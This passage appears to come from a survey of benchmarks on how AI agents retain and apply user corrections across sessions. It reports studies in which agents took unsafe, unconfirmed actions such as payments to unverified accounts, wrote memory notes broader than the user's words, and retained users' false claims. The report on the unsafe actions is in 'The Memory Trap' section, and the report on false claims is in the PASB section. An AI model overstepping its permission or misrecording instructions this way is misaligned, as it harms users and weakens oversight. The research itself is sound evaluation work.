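The tools are mocks that return prepared results, so every system gets the same evidence. The agent and its instructions also stay the same at test time, and only the text from the memory system differs. In the main results, the agent was Claude Opus 4.7, and each system ran each scenario five times.

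| Memory at test time | What it saves | Average compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing | 10% |
| Mem0 | Facts from conversations | 12% |
| Zep | Facts linked in a graph | 15% |
| AWM | Workflows from past runs | 34% |
| Memp | Step-by-step procedures | 49% |
| Plain retrieval | Pieces of past sessions | 55% |
| forge_dc, the authors' system | Short rules | 95% |

The forge_dc system compiles each chain of corrections into a one-line instruction and identifies the point in the task where that instruction would have prevented the mistake. It inserts formatting rules at the start of every session and other rules between tool calls, when the agent's work begins to resemble what preceded the original error. This uses about 159 tokens per question, compared with 1,705 for plain retrieval.

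Fact memories scored low partly because of how they were set up. In these runs Mem0 supplied an average of 25 tokens per question and Zep supplied 4, so on most questions the agent had almost no remembered information to use. Vahdat and Vaezipoor acknowledge that other settings might improve both systems. Their result shows that a system built for facts can easily fail to pass on a correction, but not how well such a system could do if configured carefully.

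Ten of the 71 scenarios test whether the system learns from the agent's own failed tool calls, not from user corrections. Plain retrieval scored only 10% on them. Without these ten, plain retrieval would average about 62%, while forge_dc would stay near 96%.

Running each scenario five times adds less information than it seems to, because most scenarios average exactly 0% or 100%. The useful sample size is 71 scenarios, and fewer within a category. Two categories have only three scenarios each, so one scenario can move the category's score by 33 points.

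DC-Bench has no condition that restates the correction alone just before the probe. In a related experiment on 54 scenarios, the researchers left the conversation about Acme in the context. The agent complied 69% of the time, and 90% of the time when forge_dc also supplied its rules.

Zhou and colleagues designed their test to evaluate their own system, as did Vahdat and Vaezipoor, and both systems won by a wide margin. Vahdat and Vaezipoor say that one team built the benchmark, the five versions of their system, the scoring rubrics and the adaptations of AWM and Memp. They also describe how each version addressed weaknesses in the one before, so the scenarios probably helped shape the system they scored. Zhou and colleagues took their tasks from existing benchmarks but wrote the user profiles themselves. The baseline results and the failures of plain retrieval are more trustworthy than the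 exact size of either lead. Nobody has yet run TellOnce and forge_dc on the same test.

### Rules the user never stated

Users can correct an agent only after it makes a mistake, but the agent could avoid some mistakes by asking first. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do. In its benchmark, ATRBench, a simulated user has standing rules, such as avoiding crowded or loud events, but doesn't volunteer them. During the learning sessions, the agent does everyday tasks, such as booking travel, and may ask questions. The researchers then freeze the accumulated transcripts, the user goes offline, and the agent has to handle new requests, such as an invitation to a crowded event.

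The benchmark has 20 personas, 284 rules and 568 learning sessions, with one test per rule. The researchers kept a test only if a model that knew the rule usually passed it and a model that didn't know it usually failed. A program, rather than a judge model, scores the agent's first relevant decision by checking which tool it used and the values it gave that tool.

Across eight models, agents without special instructions passed 15.0% to 23.7% of the tests. When the researchers supplied the rule directly, the same models passed 82.5% to 96.7%. The gap between this baseline and ceiling is unusually wide, largely because of the filter.

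Telling agents that they could ask about lasting preferences helped little. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, rising from 20.1% to 32.0% against a ceiling of 96.7%. Its normalised score is (32.0 − 20.1) / (96.7 − 20.1), or about 0.16. When agents had to ask one such question in every session, seven of the eight models complied, but only 6% to 10% of their questions matched a hidden rule.

Agents usually followed the rules they learned. The four models that asked enough questions to be judged complied in 78% to 100% of tests of rules they had obtained, although each figure is based on fewer than about 40 rules. This setup makes remembering easier, because the full transcripts stayed in the context, with no summary or search in between. The agents' main failure was not finding out the rules. Nothing in the learning tasks pointed to a particular rule, so agents partly had to guess what to ask.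 With a correction, the user supplies the rule, even if unclearly.

### Tests that a rule stays out of the way

All the scores described so far reward an agent for applying a rule, but they would do little to penalise one that applied every rule everywhere. In the TellOnce evaluation, such an agent would lose points only if a misapplied rule broke another preference or spoiled the task. Detecting this behaviour requires probes in which the agent should ignore its memory.

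In DC-Bench, an agent with no memory scores 100% on seven of the 71 scenarios, because the correct response is what it would have done anyway. The labels on these scenarios describe cases such as a correction that should apply to only one company, or a rule from one job, such as financial analysis, that shouldn't affect another, such as customer support. These seven scenarios account for nearly all of the agent's 10% overall score.

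The forge_dc system passed all seven scenarios, while each of the four earlier versions failed at least one. On a scenario labelled negative transfer, plain retrieval scored 40% and the other three scored 0%, so saved corrections made the agent worse than no memory. Seven scenarios can show that this happens, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

*COUNTERMEM* uses look-alike tasks, which closely resemble an earlier task but differ in the condition that made the correction right. Its method reduced harmful use of memory on these tasks from 27.6% to 11.8%. The rate rose to 34.2% in an experiment that the paper presents as support for storing explicit conditions with each correction. In the debug-files case, the condition might be "files that the agent created itself".

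Scoring has to account for both misuse and neglect of memory, because an agent could avoid every misuse by ignoring its memory. For each case, the judge's instructions in *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describe how a preference may legitimately affect the answer and what would count as taking it too far or neglecting it. Merely mentioning a preference does not count as misuse.

A rule can also get the wrong scope because of where the software stores it. Wang, Unal and colleagues gave simulated users rules about a summary document, such as its file name and date format, and some users had different rules for different agents. The users stated their rules only in the first of three rounds. After the freeze, agents followed 79% of the rules when each combination of user and agent had its own memory, but only 20% when each user had a single memory for all agents. A single memory could have recorded which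 agent each rule was for, but evidently it seldom did. MIXUA, a system that chooses among four levels of sharing, reached 90%. Here again, the researchers built the leading system, and they tested standing instructions rather than corrections.

Zhou and colleagues separately tested how TellOnce decides a correction's scope. They wrote 24 recurring corrections in eight versions each, some lasting, some for the current task only and some with an unclear trigger. TellOnce's learning procedure rejected all 48 temporary ones, set aside all 24 unclear ones and accepted 113 of the 120 lasting ones. The selector that later chooses relevant rules found 93% of them when 47 rules were stored, but 80% when 497 were stored.

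### "You don't need to keep asking me"

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of agents carrying corrections too far. The agents, mostly Anthropic's Claude models, began with harmless coding chores such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. The first time the agent asked for confirmation, the user objected with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the job and wrote a note for later sessions. The objection is a real correction, unlike the rules in many of these tests.

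The researchers then loaded the note into a fresh session with a task where acting without asking could do serious harm, such as a payment run to an unverified account. The 300 simulated tasks covered coding and everyday life. In 200 the agent should have asked the user, and in the other 100 it could have found the problem with a check of its own.

Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took the unsafe action in fewer than 1% of runs. With a memory note from the chores, Sonnet took it in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the set of tasks. The effect was about as large in everyday tasks as in coding tasks. It also extended to the agents' own safety checks, which the user had never mentioned.

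Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can overgeneralise a user's words. Let S(H) be the situations in which the user's original words justify a behaviour, and S(m) the situations the saved note covers. If S(m) includes situations outside S(H), the agent overgeneralised when it wrote the note. If the agent applies the behaviour outside S(m), it overgeneralised when it read the note. For example, if the user's words allow acting without asking only for routine clean-ups but the note says "act without asking", an agent that follows the note exactly will fail to ask on every other task that needs a question first.

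Both kinds occurred. On a five-level scale of scope, 93% of 599 notes were broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average. One of Sonnet's notes reads "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". But when the researchers replaced the note with the raw transcript of the chore, which can't overstate what the user said, the unsafe rate was still 10% to 60%. On tasks where the agent carried out a batch of reviewed decisions with one harmful item among them, Sonnet did as badly with the transcript as with the note. Saving the user's exact words reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The breadth of a note also didn't reliably predict how often the agent acted unsafely, so reading the notes can't replace testing the agent's behaviour.

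The user's phrase is ambiguous, and a human assistant might also read it as general permission for small jobs, but few would extend it to a large payment. The experiment probably overstates the everyday risk, because each agent had only one note, which was always loaded, and every test task fell outside that note's proper scope. A real memory would contain other notes, perhaps including one about payments, and most later tasks would be routine.

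Complaints about overly soft feedback had a similar effect. In another experiment, users blamed a setback, such as a failed exam, on feedback that had reassured them when it should have corrected them. With notes from those conversations, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. The agent had retained the complaint, and its score would probably have improved on a test that contained only bad arguments.

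### When the saved statement is wrong

A retention test treats the user's correction as right and measures whether it lasts. Users can also be mistaken, and an agent that retains their corrections will retain their mistakes in the same way. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called PASB to measure this. In one of its 1,600 tasks, a user says that throwing belongings away is never correct and favours a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. The software then wipes the conversation but keeps the agent's notes. In a fresh chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for clients without mentioning the method, and the agent recommends it.

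The researchers ran 16 models in two open-source agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. A judge model scored three answers in the second chat on whether each answer sided with the claim, used it in its reasoning, treated it as fact or extended it. The average failure rate over those four measures was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it hadn't.

With nothing saved, agents' answers leaned towards the claim 35.6% of the time, which is a rough baseline. But the agents chose what to save, so the two groups differ in other ways. For example, the agents were more likely to save a claim phrased as a procedure than a passing opinion. Among runs of the same task, the gap was 28.4 points, smaller than the overall 32.5 but still large.

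The claims may not all have been wrong, because half of the tasks come from an online advice forum and use the top community comment as the correct answer.

In 38.8% of runs, the agent gave the claim more authority in its notes than the user had, recording it as a stable preference, a background fact or a reusable procedure. Even when the later questions came from a different domain, the failure rate was 43.4% with a saved claim and 17.8% without one. Newer models failed less often overall, but the latest generations still failed 2.4 times as often with a saved claim (40.8%) as without one (16.8%).

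Mao and colleagues also tested ways to undo the damage, using MiniMax-M3. When the user took the claim back in conversation, the failure rate on questions in the same domain fell only from 36.3% to 33.6% in Hermes-Agent. When the user asked the agent to correct or delete the saved note, it fell to 30.3%. The results in OpenClaw were similar.

About three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after two rounds of such requests, so the improvement can't have come from deletion alone. Perhaps some notes now contained the correction next to the claim. If a user has given an agent a bad rule, asking to see the note works better than saying "forget what I said about that."

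## Memory benchmarks that score answers or finished tasks

In the most widely used tests of agent memory, nobody corrects the agent's work. A system goes through a long series of prepared sessions, then answers questions about them or does tasks that depend on them. These benchmarks are much larger than most frozen-memory tests. How relevant they are to corrections depends on what changes during the sessions and what the researchers score.

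### Questions about past conversations

LoCoMo and LongMemEval, both from 2024, set the pattern of having a system take in conversations spread over many sessions and then answer questions about them. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) found in *From Recall to Forgetting* that the evidence for 94% of LoCoMo questions and 85% of LongMemEval questions comes from at most two earlier sessions.

They also counted how often the relevant information changes before a question. It never changes in LoCoMo and changes at most twice in LongMemEval. The LongMemEval average is also two, so the count probably covers only the questions about updates. A system could store every statement and revise none without losing points on LoCoMo. After a correction, however, the history holds both the old behaviour and the user's objection to it, and the system has to give the objection priority.

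He, Wang and colleagues wrote in *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (February 2026) that memory systems had nearly reached the maximum score on both benchmarks. A system with such a score is good at finding one or two statements when a question names their subject.

### Facts that change between sessions

Uddin and colleagues built Memora, a benchmark in which information changes often. Ten simulated users talk to an assistant over a week, a month or a quarter, for an average of 155, 615 or 1,991 sessions. The users add, change and withdraw information about their preferences, activities and goals. On average, 2.7 updates or deletions precede a question in the weekly version and 14.8 in the quarterly one. The assistant then has to recall information, combine several pieces of it or recommend something.

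Each question comes with a list of items that the answer should include and a list of outdated items that it should leave out. Three judge models vote on each item, and the results go into one formula:

score = max(0, *P* − *λ* × (1 − *F*))

Here *P* is the share of required items that the answer includes, *F* is the share of outdated items that it leaves out, and *λ* is the number of outdated items divided by the total number of required and outdated items.

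Suppose a question has three current items and two outdated ones, so *λ* is 0.4. An answer that contains all five items scores 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.6, and an answer with two current items and no outdated ones scores 0.67. Repeating everything ever stored can therefore score almost as well as a careful answer with one omission. That penalty would be too mild for a corrected habit, because an agent that leaves debug files behind has broken the rule however many other rules it followed.

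On recall questions, every model and memory system scored lower in the quarterly version than in the weekly one. The memory system A-Mem, which had the best weekly score, fell from 71.8 to 40.8 out of 100. The penalty for outdated information lowered the memory systems' combined score for the three tasks (out of 300) by an average of 18 points in the weekly version and about 30 in the quarterly one.

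Plain language models received as much of the history as their context windows allowed. Without extended reasoning, their average penalty shrank from about 33 points to 18, which Uddin and colleagues attribute to histories that outgrew the context windows, so the models missed old and new information alike. A small penalty can therefore mean that a system has forgotten nearly everything. The memory systems all used GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, to write their answers and might do better with a current one.

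The researchers read 25 wrong recommendations from the best memory system for that task and found that 16 relied on outdated preferences. In one case, the user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, and the agent suggested a historical biography. This resembles an agent returning to a habit the user had corrected, but this user had reported a change of taste rather than objected to the agent's behavior.

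MemoryAgentBench, from 2025, has a selective forgetting section, whose 800 questions test whether a system answers from a revised fact instead of the original. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, ran this section on the built-in memory of several toolkits for building agents, mainly with the small model gpt-oss-20b. The best score on questions about a single fact was 20.2 out of 100, and every design scored below 5 on questions that require chaining several facts.

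Orogat and colleagues explain that these toolkits can add entries to memory but can't revise or remove them. They ran each configuration once and left out separate memory products such as Mem0, so the scores measure the toolkits' own memory rather than the best memory performance possible.

### A trade-off between old values and lost facts

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) measures how memory gets worse over a system's working life. The main version of its benchmark, AgingBench, has 50 sessions totalling about 122,000 tokens, with questions at ten checkpoints from session 8 onwards. A program compares each answer with a key, without a judge model.

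The table shows two kinds of failure by session 50 for seven of the ten memory systems. GPT-6 Luna both maintained the memory and produced the answers.

| System | How it stores and supplies memory | Facts no longer in memory | Revised facts answered with an old value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive RAG | Keeps raw passages and searches them | 0% | 54% |
| MemoryOS | A model writes entries and searches them | 0% | 85% |
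| Mem0 | A model writes entries and searches them | 8% | 35% |
| SimpleMem | A model writes entries and searches them | 0% | 9% |
| Self-managed | The model keeps its own notes, always in context | 9% | 6% |
| Summarize | A summary, always in context | 56% | 13% |
| Consolidating | A memory that the model rewrites, always in context | 97% | 4% |

The consolidating memory gave the fewest outdated answers. It tracked the latest value of facts that kept changing but lost nearly all the facts that never changed. A correction that a user gives once and never mentions again is one of these unchanging facts, so a benchmark that scored only outdated answers could give the best score to the system most likely to lose it.

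Self-managed notes did well on both measures, but only with a capable model. With GPT-4o mini, they lost 76% of the facts and gave old values for half of the revised ones.

An agent that stores everything may still fail to retrieve the right entry. In the Naive RAG system, accuracy on unchanged facts fell by 37 points by session 50, although all of them were still in the store. Similar entries had accumulated, and the model increasingly answered with a value that belonged to somebody else. The equivalent error with corrections would be applying the clean-up rule from a different project.

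### Rules for working with one user

*DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests memory of material much closer to corrections. Alongside ordinary facts about the user, it covers how a particular agent should work with a particular user, including the agent's role and its limits, procedures for working together, and decision rules learned from the user's feedback. The benchmark has 3,065 simulated histories, each with about 17 sessions, and 61,210 questions. Nine annotators checked which memories each session should add or remove.

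The researchers tested 20 models in two ways. When they supplied the correct memory entries with each question, the models answered 78.7% to 96.3% of questions correctly. When the models had to build, update and search their own memory, average accuracy was 47.7% for the 16 open-weight models and 57.4% for the four proprietary ones. The best model, Kimi K3, reached 74.9%. The first test shows how accurately each model can answer when it has the right memory entries, and the gap between the two tests shows how much accuracy it loses in building, updating and searching memory.

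Much of the loss occurred at the start, when the open-weight models saved only 15% of the entries that the annotators thought they should. Their F1 scores, which combine missed and unwanted entries, were about 50% for rules about the agent's role and procedures, 25% for facts and 16% for events. This seems to conflict with the SWE-chat audit, where summaries lost instructions about how to work far more often than requested features. A likely reason is that the prompts for creating the simulated users describe people who habitually set and update rules for their assistant. Such rules are easier to notice than a complaint such as "You left debug files again."

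The models were also bad at removing old entries. The researchers gave each model the correct memory so far and the latest session, and asked which entries the session had made obsolete. On average, 84% of the entries that open-weight models deleted should have been kept, compared with 78% for proprietary models. The scoring requires an exact match on the entry's number, so deleting a near-duplicate counts as an error. Even so, an agent could easily delete a correction that still applies, and the user would not find out until the mistake returned.

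Tao and colleagues sort wrong answers into six types:

- Timeline confusion, such as failing to combine an earlier instruction with a later change to it.
- Adjacent rule leakage, where a neighbouring rule or detail replaces the right one.
- Incomplete or over-inclusive sets, such as naming the wrong supplements that depend on a user's breakfast routine.
- Failure to connect an example to the rule behind it.
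- Substitution of a similar name or item.
- Mixtures of these.

In one case of adjacent rule leakage, a user updates a meeting log after meetings because typing during them makes the user stop listening. The memory also contained a complaint that the log fills up with half-made decisions. Nine of the 20 models got the question wrong, mostly by giving this complaint as the reason the user waits until after meetings.

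The judge model, GPT-5 mini, graded that case inconsistently. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-397B both gave the right reason and then added the neighbouring one, but GPT-5 mini marked Kimi's answer correct and Qwen's wrong. Over a larger sample, it agreed with human annotators on 86.5% of answers. Scores also depend on the judge. On a subset of the questions, Kimi K3 scored about 75% with GPT-5 mini and 63% with either of two other judges, although the ranking of the models hardly changed.

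In another case, the assistant had agreed to use a five-line format for workout check-ins, with the type of problem on the fourth line and "problem type: none" if nothing was wrong. The models had to state which line gave the problem type and what it should contain. Half of them failed, nine by leaving out the line's position and one by saying it was the fifth. The other half described the format correctly, but the test did not require them to write a check-in.

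### A corrected fact and a corrected habit

This difference between describing a rule and following it matters more for some corrections than for others. Suppose a user tells an agent that the weekly report goes to Ana, not Marc, and on the same day complains about leftover debug files. When the user asks about both a month later, the agent answers that the report goes to Ana and that it should remove debug files before stopping. A question-based benchmark would mark both answers correct.

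The user then asks the agent to send the report and fix a bug. The agent sends the report to Ana, fixes the bug and leaves two scratch scripts and a log in the workspace.

| What the researchers score | Corrected fact | Corrected habit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer to a direct question | Correct: "Ana" | Correct: "Remove them before stopping" |
| Finished task | Passes, because Ana has the report | Passes, because the bug is gone |
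| The corrected behaviour | Passes, because Ana is the recipient | Fails, because three files remain |

To send the report, the agent has to choose a recipient, so it has a reason to look up that fact, and a wrong choice shows in the result. But the agent can fix a bug without thinking about leftover files, and unlike the direct question, the bug report doesn't mention debug files.

Systems use even facts less reliably than the example suggests. Zhu and colleagues turned their direct questions into requests that depend on the same information, such as drafting an email to "my gym". Accuracy fell across the memory systems and scenarios they tested, from the earliest sessions onwards. Search-based systems often failed to find the entry because the request did not name it. Systems that kept their memory in context more often had the information but did not use it. Most wrong replies looked complete,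 and only a minority asked the user for the missing detail. The researchers therefore treat scores on direct questions as a rough upper bound on reliability in use.

### Tasks that depend on earlier sessions

MemoryArena (He et al.) tests memory with sequences of tasks in which the later ones cannot be done properly without results from earlier ones. In one set of tasks, an agent buys a camera body in one session and in a later session has to choose a lens that fits it. In the others, it plans a group trip as more travellers join, narrows down a web search, or works through a long derivation in mathematics or physics.

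With its whole history in context, GPT-5.1 mini got 58% of individual purchases right but completed only 1% of the shopping tasks. It got fewer purchases right with separate memory systems (27% to 50%) or with search over past sessions (52% to 56%). On web searches, whose sessions can each exceed 120,000 tokens, it gave the right final answer 6% of the time with the full history and 28% with one method of searching past sessions.

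No system planned a group trip that satisfied every traveller. Memory alone is unlikely to explain this, because the trip histories averaged about 41,000 tokens, which fits in the model's context. Each traveller's itinerary also has about 30 slots to fill under interlocking constraints. When an agent with the full record still fails every task, the success rate doesn't measure how much a memory system preserves.

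MemoryArena also tests memory only of earlier purchases, plans and results, and its users never object to how the agent works. Buying an incompatible lens makes a task fail, but a habit the user doesn't want may not. To test corrections with MemoryArena, Zhou and colleagues had to add user preferences to its travel tasks and score violations separately.

### The same run with one thing changed

An experimenter can measure what memory contributes by running the same tasks with saved memory switched on and off. The main results of Memora, *DyadMem* and MemoryArena include no run without memory, so a reader cannot tell how many successes depended on it. Some clearly didn't, because in *DyadMem* 27% of the correct answers from the small model Qwen3-4B had no support in the memories it had retrieved, compared with 8% for Kimi K3.

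A comparison of this kind needs many tasks if success is the only measure. With 200 independent tasks in each condition and a success rate near 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 10 percentage points either side of the estimate, so a real gain of three points would usually go undetected. Even a precise estimate of no difference wouldn't show that the agent had lost its corrections, since task scores hardly moved in the TellOnce evaluation either.

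Zhu and colleagues also use matched runs, but to test what happens when the model that maintains a memory is replaced. They swapped the model at session 30 in only one run of each pair. Stores that search past material lost almost nothing, but memories that the model rewrites sometimes lost a great deal. In one switch between two Claude Haiku models, 64% more of the stored facts were missing by session 50 than in the run without a switch. In another pairing, the swap improved retention by 21 points. A routine upgrade could therefore erase a user's corrections even though neither the user nor the agent revoked them.

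They also ran the same questions under three conditions to locate the failing step. The agent used its own memory as normal, received the relevant entries from its own store, or received the relevant passages from the original conversations. If accuracy rises from the first condition to the second, the agent's search missed something in the store. A further rise in the third condition points to information that the system failed to save in usable form. Any remaining errors are cases where the model answered wrongly despite having the evidence.

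### How far a recall score limits retention

A low recall score can rule out good retention, but a high one only shows that a behavioural test is worth running. Suppose the correction is available to the agent on a share *q* of the occasions when it applies, and the agent otherwise behaves as if it had never been corrected. Compliance can be at most *q* × ceiling + (1 − *q*) × baseline. In the invented debug-files example (baseline 30%, ceiling 90%), the limit is 60% if the rule is available half the time and 87% if it is available 95% of the time. Even in the second case, compliance could be close to 30% if the agent seldom applies the rule.

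Benchmark scores also tend to overstate *q*, because direct questions make the relevant memory easier to find than ordinary requests do.

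## Separating failure to remember from failure to comply

If an agent leaves debug files behind after the user has complained about them, the files alone don't reveal whether it lost the complaint or still had it in context and didn't follow it. A better memory system would help only with a lost complaint. Some classifications of agent errors combine these failures. For example, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) uses "catastrophic forgetting" for both failing to retain an instruction and failing to apply it consistently.

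The ceiling condition, in which the experimenter puts the rule in front of the agent, helps separate failures to remember from failures to comply. Violations that disappear in this condition suggest a memory failure. Better memory alone would not prevent the violations that remain, such as the deletions in 13 of 100 inbox sessions after the user had repeated the instruction to wait. Agents vary from run to run, so the comparison needs violation rates over many tasks.

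### Five ways of supplying the same corrections

Zhou and colleagues made this comparison with real corrections. They extracted 142 cases from one person's transcripts and set aside 19 as test tasks. Each task involved a preference that had caused repeated friction, and an agent could attempt it without the original transcript. The researchers removed the preference from the task's wording and wrote 29 checks on cleanup, workflow and style. Six models attempted the tasks under five conditions, with memories and rules that came only from the other 123 cases.

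| Condition | What the agent has besides the task | Average compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rules | Nothing | 31.6% |
| Mem0 | Up to five memories that Mem0 retrieves for the task | 42.5% |
| Relevant rules | The written rules that apply to the task | 54.0% |
| All rules | All 29 written rules | 55.0% |
| Compiled rules | The relevant preferences with explicit criteria, and checks during the work | 70.1% |

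Agents with Mem0 violated 57.5% of the checks. Having every rule in the context reduced violations by 12.5 points, to 45.0%, and compiled rules reduced them by about 15 more, to about 30%. Some agents acknowledged the correction or repeated the rule in their plan but did not follow it in the finished work. Others recognised the preference but treated it as less important than the task.

With "no rules" as the baseline and "all rules" as the ceiling, Mem0's normalised score is (42.5 − 31.6) / (55.0 − 31.6), or about 0.47, so Mem0 gave agents a little under half of the improvement they got from having every rule. Using compiled rules as the ceiling would lower the score to 0.28, but that ceiling includes help from the checks, which no memory system could provide by recall alone.

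The normalised score suggests that Mem0 failed to supply rules more often than the 12.5-point gap might imply. If Mem0 worked as well as the full list on some checks and had no effect on the rest, it had no effect on about 53% of checks. The gap was only 12.5 points because agents often broke rules even when they had them, so many of the missing rules would have made no difference. If agents had complied 90% of the time when given all the rules, the same memory failures would have produced a gap of about 31 points.

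### What limits the diagnostic

Each condition has only 174 results, assuming each model attempted each task once. A compliance rate near 50% then has a standard error of about 4 points if the results are independent, and about 9 if the models tend to pass and fail the same checks. The one-point difference between relevant rules and all rules is therefore not evidence that selecting rules lowers compliance. In the main TellOnce evaluation, which had many more questions, showing agents only the relevant rules lowered violations by 1.0 to 4.8 points compared with showing them all.

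All the preferences belong to one user, and each test task came from a case in which an agent had failed to follow a correction. Preferences that agents pick up easily were unlikely to be included, so the compliance rates are probably lower than they would be for a random sample of the user's preferences.

The conditions differ in wording as well as access. For the debug-files complaint, the written rule is "Before stopping, remove temporary or debug files introduced during the task." In the corresponding Mem0 record, the user "prefers cleanup of debug artifacts before finalizing coding tasks". A model might treat a preference as more optional than an instruction, so some of the 12.5 points could come from the phrasing. To isolate the effect of access, an experimenter would have to use the same sentence in both conditions.

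Compared with relevant rules, compiled rules likewise add both explicit criteria and software that checks the agent's behaviour against them, so we can't tell from the 16-point gain how much each contributed. For debug files, the criterion is to inspect the final workspace, which is also how the researchers scored the task.

### Asking about a preference and watching for it

Another way to separate the two failures is to test the same preference with a question and with a task. Feng and colleagues did this for 1,000 preferences and 16 systems. For a user with a pollen allergy, the question is "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" and the task is to suggest a place and packing list for a spring picnic. For each preference, a system may pass both tests, recall the preference without acting on it, act on it without recalling it, or fail both.

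The utilisation rate is the share of recalled preferences that the system also acted on. It was only about two thirds for the best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its context. For GPT-4o mini, it was 16.3% with the whole history and 54.6% with Mem0. Health and therapy preferences had the lowest utilisation rate, although the systems recalled them about as well as other kinds.

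The rate covers only what each system recalled, so a system that remembers just the most obvious preferences may get a higher rate than one that also remembers the obscure ones. The four results also show that systems sometimes pass a task by luck. When users mentioned a preference only in passing, GPT-4o mini with the whole history passed 9.1% of the questions and 14.4% of the tasks, so for at least 5% of the preferences it passed the task but failed the question.

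If a model with the whole history in context answers correctly about a preference but then plans a bad picnic, it has failed to apply the preference. If a system has to search its memory, the search could also have failed, because a request for a picnic spot may not retrieve a note about pollen.

### Whether the rule reached the agent

In *Keep It InMind*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) measured the search separately from the answer. In their 125 tasks, a user states a fact, such as a tree-nut allergy, and later makes a request that doesn't mention it, such as asking for a recipe for macarons, which contain almond flour. They scored the answer, and a judge model that never saw the answer decided whether the text supplied to the assistant included the fact.

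The memory system A-Mem answered every direct question about the facts correctly. On the indirect requests, the fact was in the assistant's context only 12.0% of the time, and 9.6% of the answers took account of it. When the researchers placed the fact in the context, the same model succeeded on 84.0% of the requests. Nearly all of the loss therefore occurred because the fact was missing from the context. A test with only a direct question and a task would have wrongly suggested that the assistant remembered the fact but failed to act on it.

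One simple search system had the fact in context for only 0.8% of the requests but passed 9.6% of them. Most of those passes can't have come from memory, so its score is a rough baseline for the other systems. The researchers deliberately made the tasks hard by discarding the 700 of 1,000 candidates whose wording was too similar to the stored fact. But a correction often has just as little in common with the request it applies to. Keeping a simple user profile in context at all times raised success to 68.8%.

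### The ignore rate

Once a log shows that the right information was in the context, an experimenter can count how often the agent failed to use it. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, call this the ignore rate. Their agents handle customer support, computer systems or personal errands over groups of four to six sessions. In one session the user states a fact, such as an agreed refund amount, and tells the agent not to act on it yet. In the hardest version, the user changes the amount in a later session. The agent then has to issue the refund in a test session whose own material doesn't include the amount.

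The ignore rate is calculated from the test sessions in which the memory system supplied every value the agent needed. It is the share of those sessions in which at least one of the values is missing from the agent's actions. With an embedding search (a search by similarity of meaning), the latest value was in the context in 55 of the hardest sessions and the agent used it in 30. The ignore rate was therefore 25 / 55, or 45%, with a 95% interval from about 32% to 59%. With a cruder keyword search, it was 53%. All these sessions used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025.

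The search often returned the old amount next to the new one, with no date on either. Some agents chose the old amount, and others asked the user which was right, which also counts as ignoring the value. Agents that had the full transcripts in order succeeded on 95% to 100% of these sessions. The failures therefore depend heavily on how the memory presents the information, and it would be too strong to conclude that agents ignore half of what they remember. A memory that holds both a corrected habit and the objection to it creates the same difficulty.

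The count also tends to be too high because a program searches the agent's actions for the exact value. A person who labelled 100 sessions without seeing the program's results agreed with it on 93. In the other seven, the agent had used the value but the program missed it, usually because the agent had written it in another format.

For corrections, the corresponding figure is the share of probes on which the agent broke a rule that was in its context. This figure would need a separate baseline, unlike in Mishra and Mishra's tests, where an agent without memory never succeeded.

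Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, apply a similar separation to skills, which are saved written procedures that an agent can open during a task. They measured how often an agent opened at least one skill and, in the runs where it did, how often a judge model rated the agent as having followed the skill. The last column is the product of these two rates.

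| Model | Opens a skill | Follows it once open | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 25% | 14% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45% | 44% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96% | 35% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 60% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 73% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 76% | 72% |

Qwen3-235B opened skills as reliably as Opus 4.6 but followed them less than half as often, so a better way of finding skills would hardly help it. Compliance also declined during a run. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge scored Qwen3-32B's compliance at 0.52 just after it opened a skill and 0.13 at the end, compared with 0.89 and 0.80 for Opus 4.6. A rule about what to do before stopping therefore applies when the weaker models follow instructions least.

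### Other explanations and their controls

A pass or a failure can also have causes that involve neither memory nor a willingness to follow the rule.

| Other explanation | Example with debug files | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent would have complied anyway | It tidies up by habit | Run the same task without the correction |
| The chance to err never arose | The bug needs no scratch files | Establish beforehand that the task invites the mistake |
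| The agent cannot do the task | It gets stuck before the clean-up stage | Run it with everything it needs in context |
| The current request conflicts with the rule | The user wants to keep today's log | Mark such tasks in advance and score them separately |
| The test reveals the rule | A question asks whether the workspace is clean | Ask in a separate session, and search the task for hints |
| The judge model errs | It takes a requested log for a leftover | Compare its decisions with people's, or use a program |

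The run without the correction can also help in judging single decisions. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) gives agents memories that conflict with their task. Its judge model sees what the agent did on the same task without the memory, and uses that as evidence when deciding whether an action follows the memory's advice. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) has a judge compare answers given with and without memory. If the answers are the same, the memory made no difference to the answer, but the agent didn't necessarily overlook it, because a rule can agree with what the agent does by default.

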